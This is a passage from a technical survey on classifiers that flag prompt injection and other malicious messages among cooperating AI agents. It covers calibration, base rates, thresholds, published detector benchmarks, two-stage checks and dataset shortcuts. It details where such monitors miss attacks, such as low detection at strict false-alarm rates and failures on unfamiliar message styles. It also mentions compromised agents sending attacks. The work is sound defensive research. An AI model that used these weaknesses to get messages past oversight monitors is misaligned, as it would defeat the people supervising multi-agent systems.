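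*Adjusting the Outputs of a Classifier to New a Priori Probabilities* (Saerens, Latinne and Decaestecker, 2002) gives a procedure for estimating unknown new proportions without retraining. It starts from the training proportions, corrects the scores of the new messages, takes the average corrected score as the new estimate of π, and repeats until the estimate settles. When attacks are rare, the estimate is fragile because small upward errors in the scores of harmless messages can add more to the average than the real attacks do.

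The correction also assumes that only the proportions have changed and that malicious and harmless messages each look as they did in training. New kinds of attack break that assumption, and no single shift of the logits can correct for this. π also changes over time. A compromised agent may send many malicious messages within an hour after months without any. If 10% of the traffic is malicious during such an episode, the example message should score 0.15 instead of 0.0016, so an operator who keeps using the long-run value of π will underestimate the probability that a message is malicious during an attack.

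A low base rate also affects how many flags are correct. If 100 out of 100,000 messages are malicious, a classifier that flags 90% of the malicious ones makes 90 correct flags.

| False positive rate | Correct flags | False alarms | Share of flags that are correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 90 | 999 | 8% |
| 0.1% | 90 | 100 | 47% |
| 0.01% | 90 | 10 | 90% |

At a false positive rate of 1%, only 90 of 1,089 flags are correct. Lowering the rate to 0.1% raises the share of correct flags to about 47%, which may still be too low for a system that withholds every flagged message.

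In practice, the true positive rate would fall below 90%. In tests by Akinrele and Gowda, logistic regression on embeddings had an AUC of 0.93 on prompts similar to its training data. It detected 86% of adversarial prompts at a false positive rate of 10%, 71% at 5%, and 51% at 1%. With a true positive rate of 51% instead of 90%, the share of alarms that are correct in the first row of the table falls from 8% to 5%. The 51% figure is uncertain because each test set contained only 40 harmless prompts, so a single false alarm raises the false positive rate by 2.5 percentage points. Measuring a false positive rate of 0.1% would require thousands of harmless messages.

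### Choosing the threshold

A calibrated score lets the operator derive the threshold from the costs of the two kinds of mistake. Let *c*(FP) be the cost of flagging a harmless message and *c*(FN) the cost of missing a malicious one, with no cost for correct decisions. If a message is malicious with probability *p*, flagging it has an expected cost of (1 − *p*) · *c*(FP) and delivering it has an expected cost of *p* · *c*(FN). Flagging is cheaper when

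*p* > *c*(FP) / ( *c*(FP) + *c*(FN) )

A threshold of 0.5 is therefore right only if a missed attack and a false alarm are equally bad. If a missed attack is 99 times as bad as a false alarm, the threshold should be 0.01. The example message, with its corrected score of 0.0016, should be flagged only if a missed attack is more than about 600 times as bad.

The formula requires no particular balance in the training data. *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning* (Elkan, 2001) shows, with a proof, how to change the proportion of harmless training examples so that an ordinary classifier makes cost-sensitive decisions. It also argues that rebalancing has little effect on the classifiers produced by standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods. For a logistic regression, changing the threshold is simpler and needs no retraining.

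The harm from a mistake can also vary between messages. In the travel team, a deceptive request to the payment agent could do more harm than one to the hotel agent, which justifies a lower threshold for messages to the payment agent. Similarly, in an example from the documentation of scikit-learn, a Python library for machine learning, the cost of a mistake about a credit card transaction depends on the amount. Another example searches labelled data for the threshold with the lowest total cost, where approving a bad credit risk costs five times as much as rejecting a good one. That search works with uncalibrated scores, as long as the labelled data resemble live traffic in content and class proportions.

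A slower check adds a third option. Suppose that it always gives the right answer, and that using it has a loss of 1, withholding a harmless message a loss of 10, and delivering a malicious one a loss of 1,000. The expected loss is 1,000*p* for delivering a message and 10(1 − *p*) for withholding it. To minimize expected loss, the system should deliver messages that score below 0.001, check those between 0.001 and 0.9, and withhold those above 0.9. The example message falls in the middle range, so the system checks it. Without the check, the system would withhold only messages that score above 10/1,010, or about 0.01, and would deliver the example message.

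Which classifier is best also depends on the base rate and on how bad each kind of error is. *Safety-Flag* (Hu, 2026) compared language models as content moderators on about 1,400 texts, half of them harmful. Qwen2.5-32B flagged 19% of harmless texts and missed 9% of harmful ones, while OLMo-2-7B flagged 10% and missed 54%. On a balanced test, Qwen is clearly better. If only 0.1% of traffic is harmful, however, the same rates make Qwen better only if a miss is more than about 190 times as bad as a false alarm. The trade-off between misses and false alarms also depends on the threshold, which the comparison fixes at 0.5 for each model, although Hu concludes that the choice of model determines it.

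Operators who cannot estimate the relative harm of missed attacks and false alarms often choose the threshold by limiting the false-alarm rate. *Confidently Wrong* (Biswas, 2026) set each prompt-injection detector's threshold at the 99th percentile of its scores on harmless prompts, so that it would flag 1% of them. The thresholds ranged from 0.004 to 0.028, far below the conventional 0.5. This method needs no calibration or example attacks, but each threshold depends on the few highest-scoring harmless prompts, which were about four of the 399 in this sample.

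### Why calibration leaves the ranking unchanged

The sigmoid, Platt scaling with a negative *A*, and the base-rate correction are all increasing functions of the logit, so they keep the messages in the same order. The AUC depends only on that order, so it stays the same.

In the travel team's ten messages, the false report that a hotel had closed scored 0.30, below two harmless messages that scored 0.40 and 0.65. Applying Platt scaling with *A* = −1.5 and *B* = 1.0 to the logits changes these scores to 0.09, 0.17 and 0.48. The order of the messages doesn't change, so the AUC of the ten messages is still 0.88. Before or after calibration, any threshold low enough to flag the false report also flags the two harmless messages. If the head ranks an attack too low because of its wording or subject, correcting the rank requires a different weight vector, a different embedding or information from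 outside the message.

Calibration therefore helps the operator choose a point on the curve of true and false positive rates, but it does not change the curve. This holds when calibration applies the same fixed function to every message. A correction that depends on the sender or the channel can change the order of the messages, because it adds information that the logit does not contain. Rounding can also create ties, because the scores for very large logits all round to exactly 1. An operator can avoid these ties by comparing logits instead of scores.

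### Measuring calibration

Few messages share exactly the same score, so measuring calibration requires grouping them. The expected calibration error (ECE) divides the scores into bins and compares each bin's average score with its share of malicious messages:

ECE = Σ (*n*ₘ / *N*) · | average score in bin *m* − share malicious in bin *m* |

Here *n*ₘ is the number of messages in bin *m* and *N* is the total. Splitting the travel team's ten messages into two bins at a score of 0.5 gives an ECE of 0.03. The lower bin has an average score of 0.21 and is 20% malicious, and the upper bin has an average score of 0.75 and is 80% malicious. With ten equal bins, most bins contain one message or none, and the ECE of the same scores rises to 0.24. A single ECE figure from a small test set is therefore weak evidence.

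Many studies of safety classifiers use a variant of calibration error that compares the confidence score, the larger of *p* and 1 − *p*, with the share of decisions that are correct. *On Calibration of LLM-based Guard Models for Reliable Content Moderation* (Liu, Huang and colleagues, 2024) uses this definition.

The Brier score is the average of (*p* − *y*)² and needs no bins. A perfect score is 0, and a constant *p* of 0.5 gives 0.25. The ten messages have a Brier score of 0.14. It reflects both calibration and how well the values of *p* separate the two classes, whereas the ECE measures only calibration.

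When attacks are rare, a useless classifier can have an excellent ECE and Brier score. If 0.1% of messages are malicious, a classifier that scores every message at 0.001 has an ECE of zero and a Brier score of about 0.001, but its AUC is 0.5 because it gives malicious and benign messages the same score.

Biswas found a similar real case. Prompt-Guard-2, an 86-million-parameter detector from Meta, had an ECE of 0.062 on 778 harmless documents and 60 documents with injected scams or misinformation. Scoring every document at zero would have given an ECE of 0.072, only slightly worse. On the 60 attacks alone, the average gap between the score and the correct value of 1 was 0.907. Biswas proves that *m* confidently missed attacks among *N* messages add at most *m*/*N* to the overall ECE. This bound shrinks as harmless traffic grows, so the overall ECE can be low even when the detector misses most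 attacks.

The attack-only figure is also easy to misread, because even perfectly calibrated scores can be low for individual attacks. If the example message turned out to be malicious, its correct live score of 0.0016 would count as an error of 0.998. Prompt-Guard-2 still flagged 78% of the 60 attacks because its threshold was only 0.004. The figure shows that the scores cannot serve as probabilities of attack, but it greatly overstates how many attacks the detector missed.

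### Calibration on new data

Calibration fitted to one set of messages may not hold on another. Most of the evidence comes from guard models, which are language models trained to classify text as safe or unsafe. Liu and colleagues tested nine of them on twelve datasets. The lowest average expected calibration error (ECE) among the nine was 14.4% for users' prompts and 11.4% for models' responses. Several models assigned 90% to 100% confidence to most of their decisions, well above their accuracy.

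On prompts designed to bypass safety training, WildGuard had an F1 score of 92.8% and an ECE of 34.9%. (The F1 score combines the true positive rate with the share of flags that are correct.) By the paper's formula, most of that ECE must come from correct decisions made with too little confidence. Overconfidence cannot add more to the ECE than the error rate, and an F1 score of 92.8% implies that at most about 13% of decisions were wrong.

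More recent guards still have this problem. *Safety Reconstructed* (2026) evaluates guards on benchmarks outside their training data and reports the lowest average ECE, 0.0875, for its own LLaDA-Guard. LLaDA-Guard scores a text by how well a generative model of each class accounts for it. Qwen3Guard and WildGuard were among the most accurate classifiers, but their confidence was less reliable. Qwen3Guard also made substantially more wrong decisions with over 90% confidence than LLaDA-Guard did. These errors matter most to a system that sends only uncertain cases to a slower check.

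Separate models that estimate when a guard is wrong can also be poorly calibrated. *CorrectGuard* (2026) tests such models on 13 datasets left out of their training. All of them did better than assuming that the guard is always correct, but none was well calibrated, and the best had an average ECE of 0.206. An operator who used even the best model to decide which messages need a second check would rely on probabilities that are off by about 20 percentage points on average.

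Simple corrections work well with suitable data. Hu found that all six general-purpose models were overconfident and needed temperatures between 2.7 and 9.0. At a temperature of 2.7, a logit of 1.0 gives a score of 0.59 instead of 0.73. One fitted temperature per model reduced the ECE by a factor of 2.8 to 6.0 without changing any decision. However, Hu fitted the temperature on half of the pooled texts and tested it on the other half, so both halves came from the same seven benchmarks. The result shows that a good fit would probably not require two or three thousand labelled messages, but it gives little indication of how long the correction would remain valid as messages change.

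Thresholds can also fail on new data, as Biswas found after setting them on direct prompts. ProtectAI-v2, an open detector, flagged 1% of the harmless prompts used to set its threshold but 40% of harmless emails and tables. For the 86-million-parameter Prompt-Guard-2, the rate rose from 1% to 15%. A language model that Biswas used as a judge flagged only 0.1% of harmless documents but missed 80.5% of injections that tried to change the receiving model's behaviour. Its AUC on those injections was 0.91, which means it ranked the documents well, and a lower threshold would have detected many more attacks. ProtectAI-v2 had an AUC of 0.42 on the same injections, which is worse than guessing, so no threshold could have made it useful there.

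None of these studies measured the calibration of a logistic regression on frozen embeddings of agent messages. Such a head has far fewer trainable parameters than a guard model, and L2 regularisation limits how extreme its scores can be, so it may be less overconfident. Its threshold can still drift when the traffic changes. Because nearly all live messages are harmless, the share of messages flagged is close to the false positive rate, and the operator can detect a change in that rate without labels. With 0.1% malicious traffic, a true positive rate of 90% and a false positive rate of 1%, the system flags 1.09% of all messages. If the false positive rate rose to 15%, the change would be obvious within a few hundred messages. If the true positive rate fell to 20%, the flagged share would only drop to 1.02%, so detecting that change requires labelled attacks.

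## Detection of known kinds of attack, and what it costs

In published tests, logistic regression on sentence embeddings has reached AUCs between 0.61 and 0.93. The method was nearly the same each time, so most of that range probably comes from differences in the data. All of these tests used prompts to a language model rather than messages between agents.

### An early test on 467,057 prompts

Ayub and Majumdar (2024), in *Embedding-based classifiers can detect prompt injection attacks*, combined six public datasets into 467,057 different prompts, 24% of them malicious, and embedded each prompt with three encoders. They trained three kinds of classifier on 80% of the prompts and tested them on the rest. The classifiers were logistic regression, random forest (which averages many decision trees), and XGBoost (which adds trees one at a time to correct the errors of earlier ones).

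| Encoder | Numbers per embedding | Logistic regression | XGBoost | Random forest |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI text-embedding-3-small | 1,536 | 0.637 | 0.726 | 0.764 |
| gte-large | 1,024 | 0.612 | 0.690 | 0.731 |
| all-MiniLM-L6-v2 | 384 | 0.608 | 0.687 | 0.730 |

The figures are AUCs. Logistic regression came last with every encoder, which suggests that a linear boundary fit these data poorly. Ayub and Majumdar had expected this because two-dimensional plots of the embeddings showed no clear gap between the classes. The plots are weak evidence because their two dimensions captured only 24% to 27% of the variation, and a boundary could lie in the others. The AUCs are better evidence, but about 97% of the prompts came from one dataset before deduplication, so the AUCs mostly reflect how that dataset's prompts were labeled.

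The best random forest also had a higher AUC than four released detectors, which scored between 0.500 and 0.594. Its lead in F1 score, 0.868 against at most 0.860, means little. Three of the released detectors had a precision of 0.76 to 0.77, close to the share of harmless prompts, and a recall above 0.90. If the calculation treats harmless prompts as the class to find, a detector that labels every prompt harmless would have similar precision and recall, and an F1 score of 0.87.

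Ayub and Majumdar drew their training and test prompts from the same datasets, and they did not report detection at a low false positive rate. Later studies test on whole datasets held out of training, as in the leave-one-dataset-out tests of *When Benchmarks Lie* (2026), or report how many attacks a detector catches while flagging only 1% of harmless texts.

### Lexical, semantic, structural and transformer detectors

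Akinrele and Gowda did both in May 2026, and compared four kinds of detector trained on the same 694 prompts:

- The lexical detector uses TF-IDF, which counts words and pairs of words and gives less weight to those that are common across texts. Logistic regression turns the counts into a score.
- The semantic detector is the frozen-embedding classifier described earlier, with bge-small-en-v1.5 as its encoder.
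- The structural signals come from hand-written rules with fixed weights. An attempt to override earlier instructions adds 3.6 points, for example, and a harmless discussion of such attacks can subtract 1.0.
- The transformer detectors are RoBERTa and DeBERTa, two language models that Akinrele and Gowda fine-tuned for the task.

The training prompts came from three public datasets, two of harmful requests and one of prompt injections. Akinrele and Gowda repeated the training on three random splits and averaged the results. They tested each detector on 149 held-out prompts from these datasets and on three outside sets, each half malicious. The outside sets are a mix of harmful requests and ordinary instructions (768 prompts), a mix of injections and harmless prompts that contain words typical of attacks (678), and a standard injection benchmark (3,986).

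Each cell gives the AUC, followed by the share of attacks caught at a false positive rate of 1%.

| Detector | Same datasets as training | Harmful requests | Injections and attack-like harmless prompts | Standard injections |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| TF-IDF | 0.90, 28% | 0.67, 11% | 0.92, 23% | 0.74, 4% |
| Frozen embedding | 0.93, 51% | 0.83, 19% | 0.65, 1% | 0.80, 6% |
| RoBERTa | 0.98, 55% | 0.87, 44% | 0.83, 11% | 0.84, 10% |
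| DeBERTa | 0.99, 74% | 0.85, 34% | 0.88, 35% | 0.82, 10% |

The embedding classifier outperformed word counts on three of the four sets but did worse than both fine-tuned models on all four. On the set whose harmless prompts resemble attacks, it caught about as many attacks as random flagging would. TF-IDF had the highest AUC there, which Akinrele and Gowda attribute to telltale wording in that set's attacks. Even on standard injections, the embedding classifier caught only 6% of attacks at a 1% false positive rate and 41% at 10%.

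These detection rates are somewhat optimistic because they are based on thresholds chosen on the test prompts, whereas an operator has to choose a threshold beforehand. Akinrele and Gowda therefore also chose each threshold on validation prompts, kept it fixed, and measured macro-F1, the average of the F1 scores for malicious and harmless prompts. On standard injections, the embedding classifier scored 0.72 and both fine-tuned models scored 0.64, although the fine-tuned models had higher AUCs. The embedding classifier's threshold evidently carried over better to these prompts. Akinrele and Gowda suspect that poor calibration explains much of the models' sensitivity to thresholds, but they did not measure calibration.

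The structural rules helped in some cases. On the set with attack-like harmless prompts, combining them with RoBERTa's output raised detection at a 1% false positive rate from 11% to 28%, but lowered the AUC from 0.83 to 0.76. A combination can therefore rank prompts worse overall but still catch more attacks at the low false positive rate an operator needs.

### A sentence-embedding layer in a chatbot

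Ahmed, Saleem and colleagues (2026), in *A Layered Security Framework Against Prompt Injection in RAG-Based Chatbots*, protect a customer-support chatbot that looks up documents before answering. Its first layer screens user input with a library of attack patterns and a classifier built on the MiniLM encoder. They also fine-tuned the encoder, so the design differs slightly from one that keeps it frozen. They reported that the classifier alone had an AUC of 0.94 and caught 72% of attacks at a false positive rate of 5.1%. Akinrele and Gowda's frozen-embedding classifier caught 71% at a false positive rate of 5%, on prompts similar to its training data.

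The test was probably easy, because the 224 harmless test prompts were search questions about customer support, which look very different from attacks. GPT-4o also rewrote each attack twice, and the paper describes no step to prevent versions of the same attack from appearing in both the training and test sets. The attack counts are inconsistent too: the sources add up to 2,240, but the final table lists 2,840. The result supports the claim that sentence embeddings can separate familiar attacks from ordinary questions, but it is weak evidence that they can handle harder cases. With a false positive rate of 5.1%, false alarms would also outnumber correct flags if attacks were as rare as in the earlier base-rate example.

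### A test on messages between agents

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* uses the setting closest to that of the travel team, with three agents that plan a trip, look up facts and offer bookings. A language model, Grok 4.7, wrote 500 attacks and 500 harmless messages for this setting. Many of the harmless messages are deliberately hard to distinguish from attacks, such as quotations of attacks, authorised data exports and discussions of security flaws.

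The detector combines four keyword rules, a check of each sender's behaviour, and a language model that rates five kinds of risk. None of them is a linear classifier on embeddings, so the test does not show how well one would do.

| Components | Attacks flagged | Harmless messages flagged |
|---|---|---|
| Keyword rules | 26% | 10% |
| Behavioural check | 6% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 12B | 84% | 11% |
| All three, with Gemma 4 12B | 84% | 17% |
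| Qwen3 8B | 43% | 2% |
| All three, with Qwen3 8B | 55% | 12% |

The rules caught 130 of the 180 easy attacks and none of the 320 medium or hard ones. This partly reflects the design of the test, because an attack's difficulty largely depended on whether it contained the wording the rules target. The behavioural check had little data to analyse, since nearly all of the conversations had only one message. In a separate test on 100 longer conversations, it flagged 40 of the 50 malicious ones but also 25 of the 50 harmless ones, all of which contained legitimate repeated questions.

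Gemma's results varied by type of attack:

| Type of attack | Flagged by Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|
| Data theft | 100 of 100 |
| Misuse of tools | 47 of 50 |
| False identity | 44 of 50 |
| Prompt injection | 160 of 200 |
| False or unsupported claims, and prompts that invite them | 68 of 100 |

Gemma judged claims without looking anything up, so it may detect a wrong fact about a famous building but cannot determine whether a hotel closed last month.

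Much of the gap between Gemma and Qwen came from the thresholds. Choosing lower thresholds for Qwen on half of the messages raised its detection rate on the other half from 40% to 69% and its false positive rate from 1.6% to 4.1%. An embedding classifier tested on the same messages would need its threshold set the same way for a fair comparison.

### Fine-tuned classifiers and judges

A language model instructed to assess a text is often called a judge. It can use more context than a small classifier but is not always more accurate. Liu (2026), in *Passing the Test You Trained On*, tested fifteen released detectors and two judges on the tool outputs that agents receive. To get outputs that were certainly harmless, Liu replayed the correct tool calls from two agent benchmarks, AgentDojo and τ-bench. Liu then inserted attacks, repeated the calls, and labelled every output that changed as injected.

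At a false positive rate of 1%, the best detector, a fine-tuned model with 308 million parameters, caught 82% of the attacks on AgentDojo and all of them on τ-bench. The two judges, which also saw the user's request, caught between 54% and 78%. Results varied widely among the fine-tuned detectors. PIGuard, for example, caught 95% of attacks on BIPIA, a benchmark of emails, tables and code, but only 2% on AgentDojo.

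False alarms also add up over a task. ProtectAI-v2 flagged 30% of harmless outputs on AgentDojo at its default threshold. An agent usually reads several outputs per task, so ProtectAI-v2 would have stopped 69% of the tasks.

A judge's accuracy depends heavily on its instructions. In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Llama-3.1-8B caught between 11% and 93% of injections hidden in other content, depending on which of four sets of instructions it was given. When it caught 93%, it also flagged 19% of harmless prompts. At a false positive rate of about 3.5%, the judge caught 46% and a probe on a model's activations caught 68%. By contrast, *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models* (2026) reports an F1 score of 0.84 for the judge Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite and 0.80 for the best specialised safety model. An operator therefore can't assume the slower check is better without testing both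 on the same messages.

### Delay and cost

*Sentinel Agents for Secure and Trustworthy Agentic AI in Multi-Agent Systems* measured the delays below for the keyword rules and Gemma, and Ahmed and colleagues measured those for the pattern library and the embedding classifier. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* (2026) measured the delay for a small fine-tuned language model that writes a short explanation before its verdict. The delay for Gemini comes from *Prompt Attack Detection with LLM-as-a-Judge and Mixture-of-Models*.

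| Check | Delay per text | Where it ran |
|---|---|---|
| Four keyword rules | Under 0.04 ms for 95% of messages | Laptop |
| Pattern library | 2.1 ms | A100 graphics card |
| Embedding classifier on MiniLM | 18.4 ms | A100 graphics card |
| Small fine-tuned language model | 293 to 404 ms | Consumer-class device |
| Gemini 2.0 Flash-Lite as judge | 1.5 s | Commercial service |
| Gemma 4 12B as judge | 9.4 s | Laptop |

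The hardware differs too much for exact comparisons, but the gaps in processing time are large enough to matter. The embedding classifier, processing one message at a time, would need about 21 minutes for the 70,000 messages in METR's investigation. Gemini would need about 30 hours. Gemma on one laptop would need more than seven days, which is longer than the five days the agents took to send the messages.

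A fine-tuned classifier should be about as fast as an embedding classifier if its encoder is the same size and it produces only a score. The encoder takes nearly all of the time, since the linear head adds only a few hundred multiplications. The detectors in Liu's test have between 68 million and 1.5 billion parameters, and EmbeddingGemma 2 has 271 million. The linear classifier saves time mainly when the system already computes the embedding for another purpose, such as search. It also takes less computation to train, because developers leave the encoder unchanged.

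### Sending uncertain messages to a slower check

A keyword rule either matches or doesn't, so the four rules in the Sentinel Agents test give only one combination of detection and false alarms, a 26% detection rate with a 10% false-alarm rate. A graded score lets the operator choose among many combinations and divide messages into more than two groups. Judges can also produce graded scores, as Liu's do by comparing the probabilities of "Yes" and "No" as the first word of the answer.

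The system can then send uncertain messages to a slower check, as in the earlier example with limits of 0.001 and 0.9. *Beyond Linear Probes* (2025) runs additional parts of a classifier, which take more compute, only when the sigmoid output lies between τ and 1 − τ. With τ = 0.1, a message that scores 0.60 goes on to the next part and one that scores 0.05 does not. A symmetric band suits a system in which false alarms and missed attacks are equally bad.

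Suppose that the fast classifier costs *c*₁ per message, the slow check costs *c*₂, and the classifier settles a share *a* of the messages alone. The average cost is

*c*₁ + (1 − *a*) · *c*₂

Running the classifier first reduces the average delay when *a*, the share of messages it settles, is greater than *c*₁/*c*₂, where *c*₁ and *c*₂ are the delays of the classifier and the second stage. *Smart Model Routing for Order-of-Magnitude LLM Cost Reduction* (2026) gives this condition for two stages. With delays of 18.4 milliseconds and 1.5 seconds, the classifier saves time if it settles more than about 1.2% of messages. If it settles 90%, the average delay is about 170 milliseconds, although each escalated message still takes more than 1.5 seconds.

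AI companies already use this arrangement with other fast classifiers. In *Constitutional Classifiers++*, the first stage is a language model about a third the size of the second, and it passes on roughly 10% of the traffic. By the formula above, the two stages together cost about 43% as much as running the second stage on all traffic. *Exstill* (2026) reports that the probe of Kramár and colleagues passes about 8% of traffic to Gemini 2.5 Flash, and that the combination beats Flash alone at roughly a fiftieth of the cost. The traffic and cost figures are hard to reconcile, since running Flash on 8% of the traffic should cost about a twelfth as much as running it on all of it, unless the escalated texts are unusually short.

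The second stage can remove false alarms but cannot recover attacks that the first stage missed. At a false positive rate of 10%, the frozen-embedding classifier of Akinrele and Gowda caught 86% of attacks similar to its training data and 41% of standard injections. If a judge as accurate as Gemma was in the Sentinel Agents test then checked every flagged message, and the two stages' errors were independent, the combined system would flag 1.1% of harmless messages, 72% of the familiar attacks and 34% of the standard injections. At about the same false positive rate, the embedding classifier alone caught 51% of the familiar attacks and 6% of the standard injections. This calculation mixes results from different datasets, and the errors are unlikely to be fully independent, since a harmless message that quotes an attack could mislead both stages.

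The slower check also has to be better at the cases it receives. Akinrele and Gowda sent uncertain prompts from the embedding classifier to a fallback based on words and rules. The AUC rose from 0.65 to 0.74 on the set with attack-like harmless prompts, where word counts worked well, but fell from 0.80 to 0.69 on standard injections.

### Retraining on new attacks

Human reviewers or a trusted slower check can also supply labels for retraining. The operator can store the embeddings of past messages, add the newly labelled ones, and refit the 769 parameters without running the encoder on the old messages again. The new head is about 3 kilobytes. Fine-tuning can also be quick. *Context-Aware Prompt Injection Detection via Small Language Models in RAG Pipelines* reports a fine-tuning time of 14.6 minutes for its small language model. The linear head's advantage is therefore greatest for operators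 who retrain often or keep separate heads for different channels.

Ahmed and colleagues propose retraining their classifier every month. People review escalated responses, and the system adds the attacks and false alarms they confirm to the training data. Ahmed and colleagues do not test whether retraining improves detection. Reviewers never see attacks that no layer escalates, so those attacks never enter the training data.

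Checking a random sample of released messages would find some of these attacks, but slowly. If 100 of 100,000 messages are malicious, a first stage that catches 41% of attacks and flags 10% of harmless messages releases about 90,000 messages, including 59 attacks. A random 1% sample of the released messages, about 900, would contain 0.6 missed attacks on average. To find about six, the operator would have to check 9,000 released messages, nearly as many as the first stage escalates.

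## What the classifier learns from its training data

Logistic regression learns whatever best separates the malicious training messages from the harmless ones, even if it is unrelated to malice. Suppose the travel team's operator takes harmless messages from the team's own logs and malicious ones from a public collection of attacks, and only the logged messages begin with a booking reference. The classifier can then separate the two sets almost perfectly using the reference alone. The reference is a dataset shortcut, a feature that predicts the label only because of how someone collected the training data.

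### How a shortcut gets most of the weight

Imagine an embedding in which only two numbers differ between the groups. One reflects the format of the message. It averages +1 for the public attacks and −1 for the logged messages, with a standard deviation of 0.5. The other reflects intent and averages +0.5 and −0.5, with a standard deviation of 1. If the two numbers are independent and normally distributed, the best weight for each is the difference between its averages divided by its variance:

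*w*(format) = 2 / 0.25 = 8

*w*(intent) = 1 / 1 = 1

The offset is zero when each group has the same number of messages. This head has an AUC of 0.998 on new messages from the same two sources.

If a compromised agent in the team sends an attack that begins with a booking reference, like all of the team's messages, the attack's logit is 8 × (−1) + 1 × 0.5 = −7.5, which gives a score below 0.001. The classifier also ranks the team's messages poorly, because the format number varies among them only by chance but still has eight times the weight of intent. The AUC on these messages drops to 0.57, while a head that used intent alone would reach 0.76. L2 regularisation does not help, because it penalises large weights, and the format can separate the classes with smaller weights than intent can.

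### Leaving out a whole dataset

In *When Benchmarks Lie*, Max Fomin of the security company Zenity measures how much this inflates test results. He combined 18 public datasets, which together contain about 105,000 texts, 47% of them malicious. The malicious texts include harmful requests, jailbreaks (prompts that try to bypass a model's safety training), attempts to extract a password, and instructions hidden in emails, code and tool results. The harmless texts include office emails from the company Enron and ordinary questions to chatbots. His main classifier is a logistic regression on the final-layer hidden state of Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct at the end of the user's message.

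Five-fold cross-validation splits the pooled texts at random into five parts and tests the probe on each part after training it on the other four, so the training and test sets both contain texts from each dataset. The probe's AUC in this test was 0.996. Fomin also ran a leave-one-dataset-out test, which scores each dataset with a probe trained on all the others. The AUC over all these scores was 0.912. The share of malicious-harmless pairs that the probe ranked in the wrong order therefore rose from 0.4% to 8.8%.

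The score of 0.996 is weak evidence because of how the collection is made up. Fomin merged two password datasets for this test, which left 17 datasets. Six contain only malicious texts and five only harmless ones, so the source alone determines the label in those eleven. A rule that ignored the text and scored each message by the share of malicious texts in its dataset would have an AUC of about 0.97, going by the sizes and shares that Fomin lists. The sources are also easy to recognise. A separate logistic regression on the same hidden states identified the right dataset for 89% of texts, compared with about 6% by guessing.

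Fomin tests the probe on the official test sets of six datasets and compares its accuracy, at a threshold of 0.5, when the rest of each dataset was in the training data and when it was not.

| Dataset | Content | Dataset in training | Dataset left out |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mosscap | Attempts to extract a password | 99.5% | 79.4% |
| Jayavibhav | Half attacks, half harmless | 94.5% | 69.1% |
| Qualifire | 40% attacks | 95.8% | 77.8% |
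| Enron | Harmless emails | 99.2% | 82.6% |
| SafeGuard | 30% attacks | 97.9% | 96.7% |
| Deepset | 37% attacks | 80.2% | 77.7% |

On the Enron emails, which are all harmless, the change raised the false positive rate from 0.8% to 17.4%. An operator whose agents write in a style absent from the training data could see a similar jump.

The pooled AUC can also understate how well the probes rank messages, because it combines scores from seventeen separately trained probes. If one probe scores everything a little higher than the others, the pooled ranking gets worse even when each probe ranks its own dataset well. But some of the failures are real failures of ranking. In the six mixed datasets, where one probe scores both classes, the AUC ranged from 0.655 on BIPIA, the benchmark of emails, tables and code, to 0.994 on SafeGuard.

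Three other models showed the same pattern.

| Model | AUC in cross-validation | AUC with datasets left out |
|---|---|---|
| Gemma-3-27B | 0.999 | 0.920 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 0.996 | 0.912 |
| Qwen-3.5-4B | 0.998 | 0.845 |
| Qwen-3.5-2B | 0.998 | 0.829 |

The smallest Qwen model would rank above Llama on cross-validation alone, although it does much worse on unfamiliar sources. The figures in the last column may be slightly high, since Fomin chose the layer for each model by how accurate that layer was in the same test. He also ran a partial test on Llama-3.3-70B. Its accuracy was 83%, compared with 82% for the 8-billion-parameter version, so the larger model barely helped.

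A leave-one-dataset-out test can still be too easy when a similar dataset stays in the training data. AdvBench and HarmBench, for example, both consist of harmful requests. The probe detected 71% of such requests when Fomin left out one dataset at a time, but 45% when Fomin left out the whole category. Near-duplicate prompts can also make a test on an ordinary train-test split too easy. *Gate AI* (2026), an evaluation of one detector on 16 public benchmarks, therefore includes a run that keeps near-duplicates on the same side of the split, as well as a leave-one-dataset-out test.

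### Finding the features that depend on one dataset

A hidden state is hard to inspect because each of its numbers mixes many concepts. Fomin therefore trained another probe on the output of a sparse autoencoder, a network that converts the 4,096 numbers of the hidden state into 131,072 features, nearly all of them zero for any given text. Ideally, each feature stands for one concept, such as role play or email formatting.

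He then measured how much of each feature's weight survives when a dataset is missing:

*r*ⱼ = minᵢ ( *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ / *w*ⱼ )

Here *w*ⱼ is the weight of feature *j* after training on all datasets, and *w*ⱼ⁽⁻ⁱ⁾ is its weight after training without dataset *i*. The minimum comes from the dataset whose removal changes the weight most. If a weight of 4.0 drops to 0.12 in one refit and stays between 3.6 and 4.4 in all the others, the feature's retention is 0.03. A negative value means the weight changed sign, so a feature that had counted as evidence of an attack became evidence against one.

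Fomin calls a feature a shortcut if its retention is below 0.5. Of the 50 features with the largest weights, 14 were shortcuts on Llama-3.1-8B (28%) and 22 on Gemma-3-27B (44%). On Llama, lowering the cutoff to 0.3 reduces the share to 14%, and raising it to 0.7 increases the share to 56%.

Comparing how often a feature occurs in malicious and harmless texts would have found only some of these shortcuts. Six of the 14 on Llama were at least 1.5 times as common in malicious texts, just as a real sign of an attack would be. One of those six kept only 3% of its weight when Fomin left out the Jayavibhav dataset.

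A feature with low retention may still be useful, though. If only one dataset contains attempts to extract a password, a feature that correctly detects them will lose its weight when that dataset is removed. Mosscap, the main password dataset, accounts for six shortcuts, more than any other dataset. Retention does not distinguish between features that detect the attack and features that only detect how Mosscap's prompts look.

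Removing all 14 shortcuts also barely changed the mean AUC on the mixed datasets, which fell from 0.867 to 0.866, because other features carry much of the same information. Fomin therefore does not claim that the shortcuts he identified cause the gap between the two tests.

### Seven fixes that failed

If the probe relies on cues that identify the dataset, training it not to use them should help. Fomin tried seven methods that either do this or rebalance the data, six on Llama-3.1-8B and one on Gemma-3-27B. The last column gives the change, in percentage points, in the overall leave-one-dataset-out result.

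| Change | Effect |
|---|---|
| Train against a second classifier that tries to recognise the dataset | +0.4 |
| Remove the 16 directions that best identify the dataset | −1.75 |
| Give texts from large datasets less weight, in proportion to size | −1.0 |
| The same, in proportion to the square root of size | −0.5 |
| Give each category of attack equal weight | −0.8 |
| Balance malicious and harmless texts | −0.1 to 0.0 |
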